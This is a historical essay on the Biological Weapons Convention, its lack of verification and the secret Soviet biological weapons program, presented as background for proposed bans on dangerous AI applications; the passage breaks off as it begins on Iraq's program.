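# What biological weapons treaty violations teach about banning dangerous AI applications

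## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and why was it signed without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty under which states agree not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (the poisons that living things make). It took effect in 1975 and now has 189 parties, according to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), by the legal scholar Barry de Vries. President Richard Nixon's civilian advisers had judged the weapons to be of little use to a country with nuclear arms, though his generals wanted to keep them. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, nevertheless built the largest biological weapons program in history. The treaty gave the other parties no way to check for violations, and the program stayed secret until defectors revealed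 it. There are now proposals for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the BWC alongside nuclear and chemical arms agreements for lessons about AI.

### What Article I prohibits

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological methods (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*). But it left states free to develop and store the weapons, and reservations turned it in effect into a promise not to use them first.

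Article I of the BWC commits each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Whether a party may hold an organism depends on what the organism is for, not on a list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this purpose test the general purpose criterion.

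Article I permits a laboratory to grow the bacterium that causes anthrax if the staff need it to test a new vaccine, but bans them from growing the same strain with the same equipment for an army that wants a weapon. Quantity sometimes helps distinguish the two, since nobody needs tons of an agent to test a vaccine, but a small amount is weak evidence either way.

This trait is called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or software can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. The purpose test suits a dual-use science in one respect, because it covers agents that nobody had discovered or made in 1972 without restricting medicine. But anyone who judges compliance has to judge intent. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" beyond a few examples, and that it does not ban research on defenses against biological weapons. A state can therefore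 study dangerous organisms in a military laboratory and describe the work, perhaps truthfully, as defense.

Tuzmukhamedov reads the phrase "never in any circumstances" as giving up reciprocity, so that a party attacked with biological weapons may not make its own to retaliate. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons because the negotiators did not want to create a rule that competed with the Geneva Protocol, which covered both biological and chemical weapons. Later conferences of the parties declared that any hostile use violates Article I.

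### Duties at home, complaints abroad

Article II gave parties nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to help anyone else acquire the weapons. Article IV requires each party to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In practice, that means criminal penalties and export controls.

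The United States took longer than some governments to write the treaty's prohibitions into its own law. It ratified the treaty in 1975, but a congressional subcommittee was still hearing witnesses on a bill to do this in May 1990. The hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990), includes testimony from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s. He said the law would make American citizens and firms less likely to help a weapons program. He also thought it would protect honest scientists and companies from false suspicion, which is a real risk under a rule that depends on intent.

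The treaty has two procedures for handling problems between states. Article V obliges parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem, and in 1980 they agreed that any party could ask for a meeting of experts to do so. Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the United Nations Security Council, with its evidence, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, identify the weak point as the power of the Council's permanent members to veto an investigation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia) are all permanent members, so each can block an inquiry into itself. These three governments are also the treaty's depositaries, or keepers of its official documents.

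Neither article provides for verification, which means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, that parties use to check that others are keeping a treaty. A routine inspection of a vaccine plant is one example. Verification differs from attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an attack, a release or a banned activity. A scientist who traces an outbreak to a particular laboratory is doing attribution, usually after people have fallen ill.

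The omission was unusual even then. Tuzmukhamedov compares the BWC with other arms treaties of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency for its checks. The treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America created its own agency. The American and Soviet agreements on strategic missiles relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and radar, which let each side watch the other without entering its territory.

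### How the treaty came about

Through most of the 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject and made no progress on either. Britain separated the two on 6 August 1968, when it gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on microbiological warfare, according to the archive list in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. It submitted a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969. Frederick Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament the same day that the draft would ban producing and possessing the agents as well as using them, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

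In September 1969, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, warning that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an official history of the negotiation, the United States replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and many states kept them to deter others from doing so again. The United States argued that those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same. Biological weapons posed "less intractable problems", it said, so a ban on them need not wait for a chemical one.

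On 25 November 1969 Nixon unilaterally renounced all methods of biological warfare, ordered the disposal of existing stocks and confined the American program to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. He also endorsed the principles of the British draft. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any.

About a year later, on 30 March 1971, Moscow and its allies dropped their demand for a joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons and introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. American and Soviet negotiators then worked out a common text, and the two sides submitted identical drafts on 5 August. A newspaper report the next day, *Germ warfare pact nearer*, noted that delegates could call it the conference's first "true" disarmament measure, since earlier agreements, such as the one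 on nuclear weapons on the seabed, had banned things no nation had yet done. The draft gave states three months to destroy their stocks, which the final treaty extended to nine.

Some governments were dissatisfied with the treaty. Britain, which had originally proposed it, declined to sponsor the August draft and within days joined Canada in proposing changes. When the General Assembly commended the treaty in December by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because its representative considered the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the negotiation, called the convention a "sham" the next year and refused to sign.

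States signed the BWC in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972. Signing declares that a government accepts the text and means to join, but it brings only weak duties. Ratification, the formal act that usually follows approval by a legislature, brings the full obligations. The United States took almost three years to ratify. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back until the government had settled a separate dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and riot-control gas. The Senate approved both agreements unanimously in December 1974, and President Gerald Ford signed the ratification in January 1975. The BWC needed 22 ratifications, including those of its three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. By January 1976 the heads of all American federal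 agencies had certified to the president that their agencies were in compliance, but no outsiders checked this, and no rule required them to.

### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

Historians still argue about Nixon's motives, and the answer affects how much his decision can teach about other bans. Meselson explained the decision to Congress in 1990 on military grounds. Biological weapons were mainly useful for killing people over large areas, he argued, and the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons. A biological arsenal would therefore add nothing, while the United States was pioneering a technology that others could easily copy. Poorer states, and even dissident groups or terrorists, might then threaten the country in a way that they otherwise could not. Meselson was not a neutral witness, since he had made this argument to the government himself in 1969. But the president's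 science advisers reached much the same view at the time, calling the weapons unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act.

The view that biological weapons were useless is more fairly attributed to the civilians around Nixon than to the military leadership, which did not share it. Documents listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in 1969, and that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended an overall study to Nixon. During that study, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping the biological program. Time's *Defense*, published days after the announcement, described Nixon as rebuffing the generals, who had insisted that the country must match Soviet capabilities.

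Fear that biological weapons would spread may also have shaped what the government said in public. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. In *Biological warfare*, a book review for Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile countries. If they did, the renunciation misleadingly suggested that the weapons had little military value and were not worth the effort. Meselson's account and Tucker's are consistent if "useless" meant useless to a country that already had nuclear weapons. A government that had no nuclear weapons, or that wanted both kinds, had no reason to reach the same conclusion.

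Public pressure explains when Nixon gave up biological weapons better than it explains why he chose those weapons. In 1968 nerve agent escaped from an Army test site in Utah, and thousands of sheep died nearby. Television documentaries and congressional hearings followed, and Nixon told his advisers that the public relations side of the decision was very important. But nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and he kept the chemical arsenal for retaliation. The outcry forced a review, and the review's judgment of military value determined which weapons Nixon gave up.

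Tucker counts the heavy international criticism of the United States in 1969 for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam as another likely factor in the decision. The British draft was already under discussion in Geneva. According to an official U.S. Department of State volume on the period, the administration also expected the announcement to make it easier to win Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol and a biological weapons treaty. The Senate ratified neither in Nixon's first term.

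### Why the text has no inspections

Three reasons for leaving out verification were given at the time, one of them technical. When Britain proposed a separate treaty in 1968, it said verification was not possible. The dual-use problem shows why, since a satellite can count missile silos but cannot detect what a microbiologist intends. Britain still thought some checks were feasible. Meselson and colleagues report that its 1969 draft would have given the UN Secretary-General authority to investigate allegations that a state had used biological weapons, which leaves victims and evidence when secret production may leave neither. The signed treaty omitted even this modest power.

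Sweden disputed the technical objection. Its delegate, Alva Myrdal, drew on *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute whose board her husband chaired. According to the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, she argued that inspectors did not need to be sure of catching a cheat. A very high chance of discovery would require more monitoring than all prospective members would accept, but a chance of 30 percent, or even 10, might be enough to deter cheating. Simple arithmetic illustrates when this could work. Let *G* be the value of a secret program to the state that runs it, *L* the state's loss if the program is exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. The state can expect to lose by cheating when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If *p* is 30 percent, the loss from exposure has to be a little over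 twice the value of the program. If *p* is 10 percent, it has to be more than nine times the value. Weak inspection can therefore deter a state if the weapons are worth little to it and exposure does it serious harm. A Security Council veto undermines the second condition for the most powerful states.

Another reason was that the Soviet government generally wanted each country to rely on its own means of monitoring others, and was unlikely to accept international inspectors on its soil. According to Meselson and colleagues, the United States knew that negotiating a fuller verification system would bring difficulties and delays, and did not seek one either. Sweden and others proposed additional measures, without success.

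The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that biological weapons were not worth having. It had given them up without conditions, so the treaty required it to give up nothing more, and any state that joined sincerely was a gain. This is also why American diplomats insisted on reliable assurance of compliance for a chemical weapons ban but not for the biological one. The reasoning depended on other governments valuing the weapons as little as the United States did. The Soviet government valued them more, and its officials doubted that the Americans had really stopped.

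## Why did the Soviet Union build up biological weapons while signing the ban on them?

The Soviet biological weapons program was more than forty years old when the Soviet Union signed the BWC. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928. For most of that time the program broke no treaty, because the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of such weapons. By the late 1960s some Soviet officers wanted to close it because they thought it was useless. The government instead rebuilt it on a far larger scale, a decision it made while negotiating the ban.

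In August 1971, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of the treaty. At the end of that year, according to Milton Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the weapons program. Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the subject with Leitenberg, dates the decision less exactly, to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, but signing imposed only weak duties. It ratified the treaty in 1975, declaring that it had no biological weapons, and the full violation began when the treaty took effect that March.

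### A weapons program inside civilian institutes

Two secret decrees set up the new program. Neither is public, and historians describe them differently. Zilinskas writes that the 1971 decree gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that would do much of the work. Amy Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, attributes the founding of Biopreparat to a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers in 1973. Both accounts can be right if the first decree ordered Biopreparat's creation and the second carried it out. A public decree in 1974 promoted the same sciences for medicine, farming and industry.

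Smithson, who visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* gives the same total and puts spending at 100 to 200 million rubles a year at the program's height.

The total is less certain than this agreement suggests. Both sources list about 15,000 people under the Ministry of Defense and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture, which worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Smithson gives roughly 30,000 people in weapons work at Biopreparat, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 30,000 to 40,000, of whom about 9,000 were key scientists and engineers. These parts add up to 55,000 to 65,000 people, not counting the institutes of the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences. The figures also rely on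 the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and whose other claims historians dispute.

Estimates of output vary more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites tens to hundreds of tons of agent a year, but Smithson reports that the CIA and the U.S. Department of Defense thought Alibek had exaggerated annual production. Leitenberg gives more weight to the plants kept ready for a major war. He counts at least seven or eight, which together could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order.

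The General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, directed the military side of the program through its 15th Directorate, which also paid for Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development, supervised the entire program. Biopreparat had just under 40 facilities, and many of them made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad, so the civilian cover was partly true. Party documents referred to the weapons program only as "special problems".

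The Soviet program told scientists more about the purpose of their work as their clearance rose. Leitenberg's 2013 slides, published by CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, describe three levels. People without clearance, including the local population, heard the "open legend" that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian to make this believable. Staff with some access heard the "closed legend" that they were developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special "F" clearance learned that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had this clearance. Smithson describes a further level for scientists who worked on particular weapons.

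The closed legend presented the program as defensive work, which Article I of the BWC permits, so people could work in it for years believing, or choosing to believe, that it was lawful. According to the CISSM slides, scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists have said that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported that it was in force but did not print Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, found such ignorance hard to believe and said in effect that only a child could have missed what the work was for. Those who objected had no free press to approach, and Smithson reports that many feared extreme consequences if they quit.

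### The biochemist and the general

Nobody who made the decision to expand the program has explained it. Zilinskas writes that all Soviet papers from the time about the offensive program remain secret, and that the officers and officials who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the two interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other sources over roughly a decade. Most of what is public about the program comes from Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to follow high-level decisions. Testimony from there is better evidence of how scientists lobbied for the program than of why the generals agreed. To explain the generals' decision, Zilinskas relies largely on what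 former Soviet planners told American interviewers in the early 1990s about other weapons, chiefly nuclear ones. The published results of those interviews do not mention biology.

According to Domaradskij, the program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. A faction in the Ministry of Defense saw no need for biological weapons when the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Nixon's civilian advisers were making a similar argument. Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation may have strengthened this Soviet faction, since it implied that the weapons had little military use.

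Soviet biology was in poor condition too. Starting in the 1930s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded Stalin, and later Nikita Khrushchev, to support his false theory of heredity, and the state forbade biologists to teach genetics. The prohibition ended after Khrushchev fell in 1964, but Lysenko's followers kept senior posts, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Meanwhile, Western researchers were learning to cut and join DNA, the technique that became genetic engineering.

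Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with extensive contacts in the West, saw how far Soviet biology lagged behind. He was also an active Communist who had joined the party at 28. In 1970, in his mid-thirties, he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences and received the Lenin Prize. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Zilinskas believes Ovchinnikov concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up quickly with the West only if he presented the new biology as a weapon. Only the state funded Soviet science, so anyone who wanted to build up a neglected field had to offer its leaders something they cared about.

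In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to develop biological weapons with modern biotechnology. The source is Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy of Sciences told him the gist and said Ovchinnikov had modeled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for an atomic program. The CISSM slides name three other scientists behind the memorandum and call their motive "parochial", meaning they wanted money for molecular genetics research.

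The best-known evidence of this motive is a remark about the Central Committee attributed to Ovchinnikov. Nobody there would pay for ten new drugs, he supposedly said, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas leaves open whether the quotation is authentic. This wording comes from a 2005 interview with Serguei Popov, a former weapons scientist, 17 years after Ovchinnikov died. But *The Wall Street Journal* printed a variant, about vaccines and a virus, in 1984, when Ovchinnikov was alive and nobody had yet defected from the program. The remark is reasonable evidence of how his colleagues saw him, whatever his exact words were.

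Two less colorful pieces of evidence are stronger. In June 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader from 1964 to 1982, had personally backed his plan to modernize Soviet biology. Lederberg wrote this down the same month. Ovchinnikov spoke of medicine and agriculture, and was unlikely to mention weapons to an American, but the note confirms that he had influence with Brezhnev. In 2013 the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute praised him in a Russian newspaper for convincing the leadership of the need for "biosecurity" programs, and listed three joint decrees that followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The director described the work as protection against threats, as Russian officials still do, but he agreed with the defectors that Ovchinnikov had started it.

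Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces, and Zilinskas identifies that ally as General Yefim Smirnov. Smirnov was a doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and then been Stalin's minister of health. Since 1954 he had headed the General Staff's 7th Directorate, which was responsible for biological weapons, so he had much to lose if the skeptics won. They complained that the program was not "solving problems". Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an answer, because it promised germs better suited to war than natural ones. The General Staff replaced the 7th Directorate with the 15th, which Smirnov ran until he retired in 1985.

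Brezhnev was unlikely to overrule the military. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, told the American interviewers that Brezhnev disliked military questions so much that he trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left the minister of defense to decide what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at a Soviet research institute, added that the General Staff also defined the threats. The same institution therefore judged the danger and asked for the money to meet it. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff made the decision on biological weapons, and that once officials knew Brezhnev favored biotechnology, they carried out his wishes without asking questions.

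Brezhnev may have had his own political reason for the buildup. Some of his colleagues opposed détente, the relaxation of tension with the United States that he was pursuing. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while", and assured it that large military programs would continue in the meantime. A secret arsenal built with Western techniques would have suited that policy, though Zilinskas offers this only as a possibility.

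The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, regularly gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces, which the generals passed to the Politburo to win funding. Zilinskas thinks the GRU would have helped Smirnov in the same way, but he cites no GRU report on biological weapons. He also suggests that Soviet officers misread American publications. In November 1970 a U.S. Army journal printed an article speculating about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

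Secrecy kept most potential critics out of the decision. Officials classified the biological program more highly than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons were legal and biological weapons soon would not be. Many of the bodies that normally examined a new weapon took no part, and Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that, even in the General Staff, only a few people knew of the expansion. The coming ban therefore made the program harder to oppose from inside. An officer who thought germ weapons a waste of money could say so in 1968, but a few years later he probably did not know the program was expanding.

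The two leading historians differ on how keen the army was. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff probably didn't object to acquiring new weapons in this way. The CISSM slides describe the Ministry of Defense as "not enthused" and note that it kept using the older methods of selecting strains. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), reports that Leitenberg told a Washington audience that biologists had pushed for the program as a quick way to revive Soviet genetics. The stockpile contained no genetically modified germs as late as 1990, which gives this account some support. That could also mean that the science was slow, since the new types were ready for production by then and the country collapsed soon afterwards. But if the generals had wanted the new weapons badly, it is odd that they were still waiting after almost twenty years.

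### Why Moscow doubted the American renunciation

The United States destroyed its biological weapons in front of the press but could not prove that it had kept none. In August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour the former center of its program, Fort Detrick in Maryland, which was becoming a cancer research laboratory. Zilinskas recounts that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that the Pentagon had closed its laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and companies.

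Soviet officials wrongly suspected the Americans of hiding weapons work in civilian institutions, but the suspicion had some basis. Before 1969 the U.S. program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms, so a tour of Fort Detrick could not have resolved it. Wellerstein also offers a simpler explanation, that Soviet officials expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves. The Soviet Union hid its own weapons work in civilian institutions through Biopreparat.

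Some people in Moscow probably knew that the American biological weapons program had ended. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known, because they saw raw intelligence, though they may not have told anyone else. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found a place where such a program could have been operating between 1971 and 1992. KGB officers told Biopreparat's scientists in briefings that the Americans were building weapons, but never produced evidence. The scientists and officers who had only these briefings to go on may well have believed the claim, while those who gave the briefings may merely have found it useful.

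The United States had itself encouraged the Soviet belief that it was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. In the mid-1960s the FBI and the U.S. Army began to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical weapons through Operation SHOCKER, which included some documents on a biological toxin. They also used Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans, and other agents to misinform Moscow about which germs the United States had chosen as weapons. According to the CISSM slides, after Nixon's announcement they also began to claim that the United States was keeping a covert offensive program. Neither the National Security Council nor the CIA knew of this until 1971, when someone who had attended an FBI briefing raised the alarm. The deception ended by the middle of that year, before any state had signed the BWC. Leitenberg does not know whether the Americans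 tried to correct the false reports or simply stopped sending them.

It is hard to say how much the deception mattered. The timing fits, because the false messages ran from late 1969 to mid-1971, when the Soviet government was making its decision. Polyakov's messages also came through the GRU, which shaped the General Staff's picture of American forces. The strongest claim is in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing in their book that the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. The Federation of American Scientists draws a milder conclusion from the same book, that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed.

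The milder claim is safer. Leitenberg has seen no Central Committee paper that refers to the deception, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it. This is weak evidence by itself, since the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and the interviewees had no access to high-level intelligence. But the known accounts of the 1971 memorandum and the decision do not mention the deception either. Soviet planners had also been reacting to American work for years. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found an archive reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological program, which was real at the time. Ovchinnikov needed money and Smirnov needed to save his program regardless of any false intelligence.

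Moscow had a reason to want the weapons even if it believed the Americans had given them up. The CISSM slides list the chance to gain a unilateral advantage after the American program ended as a motive. Building would match a rival that had kept its weapons or gain a lead over one that had not, so either belief favored it, provided that exposure was unlikely. Zilinskas counts the high probability of keeping the secret among the six factors behind the decision, and the treaty as signed did almost nothing to reduce that probability. The arithmetic that illustrated Alva Myrdal's case for weak inspections applies here too. If Soviet leaders put the chance of exposure at 5 percent, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 19 times the value of the program to deter them.

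### What the weapons were for

Around 1970 the General Staff judged that the United States was ahead in strategic arms, and it most feared an all-out nuclear war. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, advocates of biological weapons could have argued to the General Staff that such a war would leave the Soviet Union in worse condition than the United States, but that epidemics among the American survivors might offset this disadvantage. In a longer nuclear war, diseases of crops and livestock could do the same. In a war with limited use of nuclear arms, biological weapons could disable ports and airfields far behind the front while leaving them intact for Soviet troops.

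China was the other possible enemy. The two countries had fought on their border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that for every General Staff exercise in the West there were three in the Far East. A significant proportion of the former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that China was the target because of its large population. But they were guessing from conversations with military colleagues, and Wellerstein reports from a talk by Leitenberg that the planners were apparently not thinking of China.

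Leitenberg's evidence counts against the American scenarios. The Soviet armed forces had sprayers and small bombs for medium-range aircraft, which he points out could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, and concludes that the targets must have been in Europe. Zilinskas's reconstruction could still be right, because nobody in 1971 could know that the missile work would fail. But it does mean that for two decades the program had no way to attack most of the United States, which was supposedly its main purpose.

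Biological weapons were attractive for any war because they were cheap and could surprise an enemy. Smithson cites Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, as saying they cost a small fraction of what other weapons did. An enemy who does not know about a weapon cannot prepare vaccines or drugs against it, so secrecy was militarily useful as well as legally necessary. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Danilevich said that Soviet chemical weapons were only for retaliation. The biological program could not be justified even that way, since the United States no longer had any biological weapons to retaliate against.

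Smithson, by contrast, argues that the purpose was clear. She describes a settled doctrine for total war, in which Soviet forces would have attacked some American and NATO targets with both nuclear and biological weapons, and others with only one of the two. She writes that in 1989 Alibek and the commander of the 15th Directorate revised which germs were meant for which kind of target. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a similar account. Both rely heavily on Alibek, who also said that a 1988 decision had assigned biological warheads to the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile.

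The evidence is against Alibek on the missile. According to the CISSM slides, he did not mention it when American officials debriefed him, and the U.S. intelligence community does not believe the system existed. Development had begun in the 1970s and stalled. Leitenberg told the audience in Washington that Alibek was right about some things and wrong about others. Alibek's account of doctrine is harder to judge. Smithson regards him as one of the few people with access to information about the whole program, but Zilinskas maintains that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about doctrine, which was the General Staff's responsibility. Until the General Staff's archives open, Alibek's version remains the testimony of one well-placed man, and it contains at least one serious error.

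In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, Seth Carus (2014) writes that almost nothing is known about how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons. The history identifies only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a program had such limited military capabilities. Russian secrecy may be hiding better ones. The CISSM slides raise another possibility, a weapons-buying program "run amok", with enormous laboratories and factories and no clear plan for using what they made. The history of the decision makes this plausible, because the scientists wanted funds, Smirnov's directorate wanted to survive, and hardly anyone else knew enough to ask what the weapons were for.

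### Why Gorbachev did not stop it

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, overruled his generals on far more important weapons. He agreed to cut nuclear missiles and destroy 40,000 tanks, yet the biological program outlasted his government. Some internal documents from his years in power are available in the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff. The journalist David Hoffman published several of them in translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

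The Politburo was discussing the program by November 1986. According to the CISSM slides, negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty prompted the discussion, because the treaty was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo planned to destroy the biological stocks and the machines that filled the weapons within 18 months. The prospect of inspections under a different treaty thus prompted a response that eleven years of the BWC had not. But the plan covered only what inspectors could most easily recognize. Advanced research was to continue, and the Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990. Smithson, drawing on Alibek, writes that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev also approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new agents and two new production plants.

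How much Gorbachev knew is disputed. Leitenberg says the documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of the illegal program while he was denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman calls Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors, acting on Pasechnik's information, protested in Moscow against a large secret program. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defense industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about it, so Gorbachev knew by then at the latest. The memorandum was selective, and Hoffman takes it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to the world.

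The Soviet Union's earlier denials had become a reason for further ones. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans about biological weapons and the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, though its officials knew the denials were false. According to the CISSM slides, when Alibek brought the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, the official reply to the ambassadors' protest, Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true."

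Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times, without success. Wellerstein reports Leitenberg's view that Gorbachev would have liked to shut it down but was occupied with other crises. The Warsaw Pact was dissolving, Germany was reuniting, Soviet cities were short of food and the Baltic republics were demanding independence. Gorbachev had also turned for support to the military and the KGB, which he would have had to confront to end the program. The Western governments kept their protests private because they did not want to weaken him. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the program had existed and had continued until March of that year.

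## Did other states that built biological weapons have better reasons?

Cross and Carus's *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) counts about two dozen countries that have run organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Seven countries had programs between the world wars, and the number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, a few years after the BWC took effect. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff, lasted a limited time and never had an effective weapon. As far as historians know, only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the means to spread germs on a large scale. Only Japan has used biological weapons extensively in war, against China during the Second World War.

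The count is probably too low, since Cross and Carus accept that intelligence services can rarely detect a small secret program. For example, many reports mention a possible Taiwanese program in the 1970s and 1980s, but none gives details, even though much is public about Taiwan's equally secret work on nuclear weapons.

States' motives for building biological weapons are hard to establish. Poland started a program in the 1930s, perhaps to match a suspected Soviet one or to have a weapon it could use secretly against an occupying army. In the Second World War, the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used germs, but they overestimated Germany's biological weapons capability. Hitler had forbidden offensive biological work, though the SS did some anyway. Cross and Carus think the thin intelligence about Germany served mainly to justify an American program that leading scientific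 advisers already wanted.

More is known about Iraq, South Africa and Rhodesia, partly because their governments fell.

### Iraq's reactor, its war and a professor's proposal

Iraq began a biological program in the 1970s, but it was faltering by the end of the decade. Smithson traces its revival to 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraqi leaders then turned to biological weapons as a strategic alternative. They believed that Israel, which had nuclear weapons it did not acknowledge, had also been working on biological ones since 1948. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, said in 1981 that Baghdad would come under attack "chemically, atomically, and by germs".

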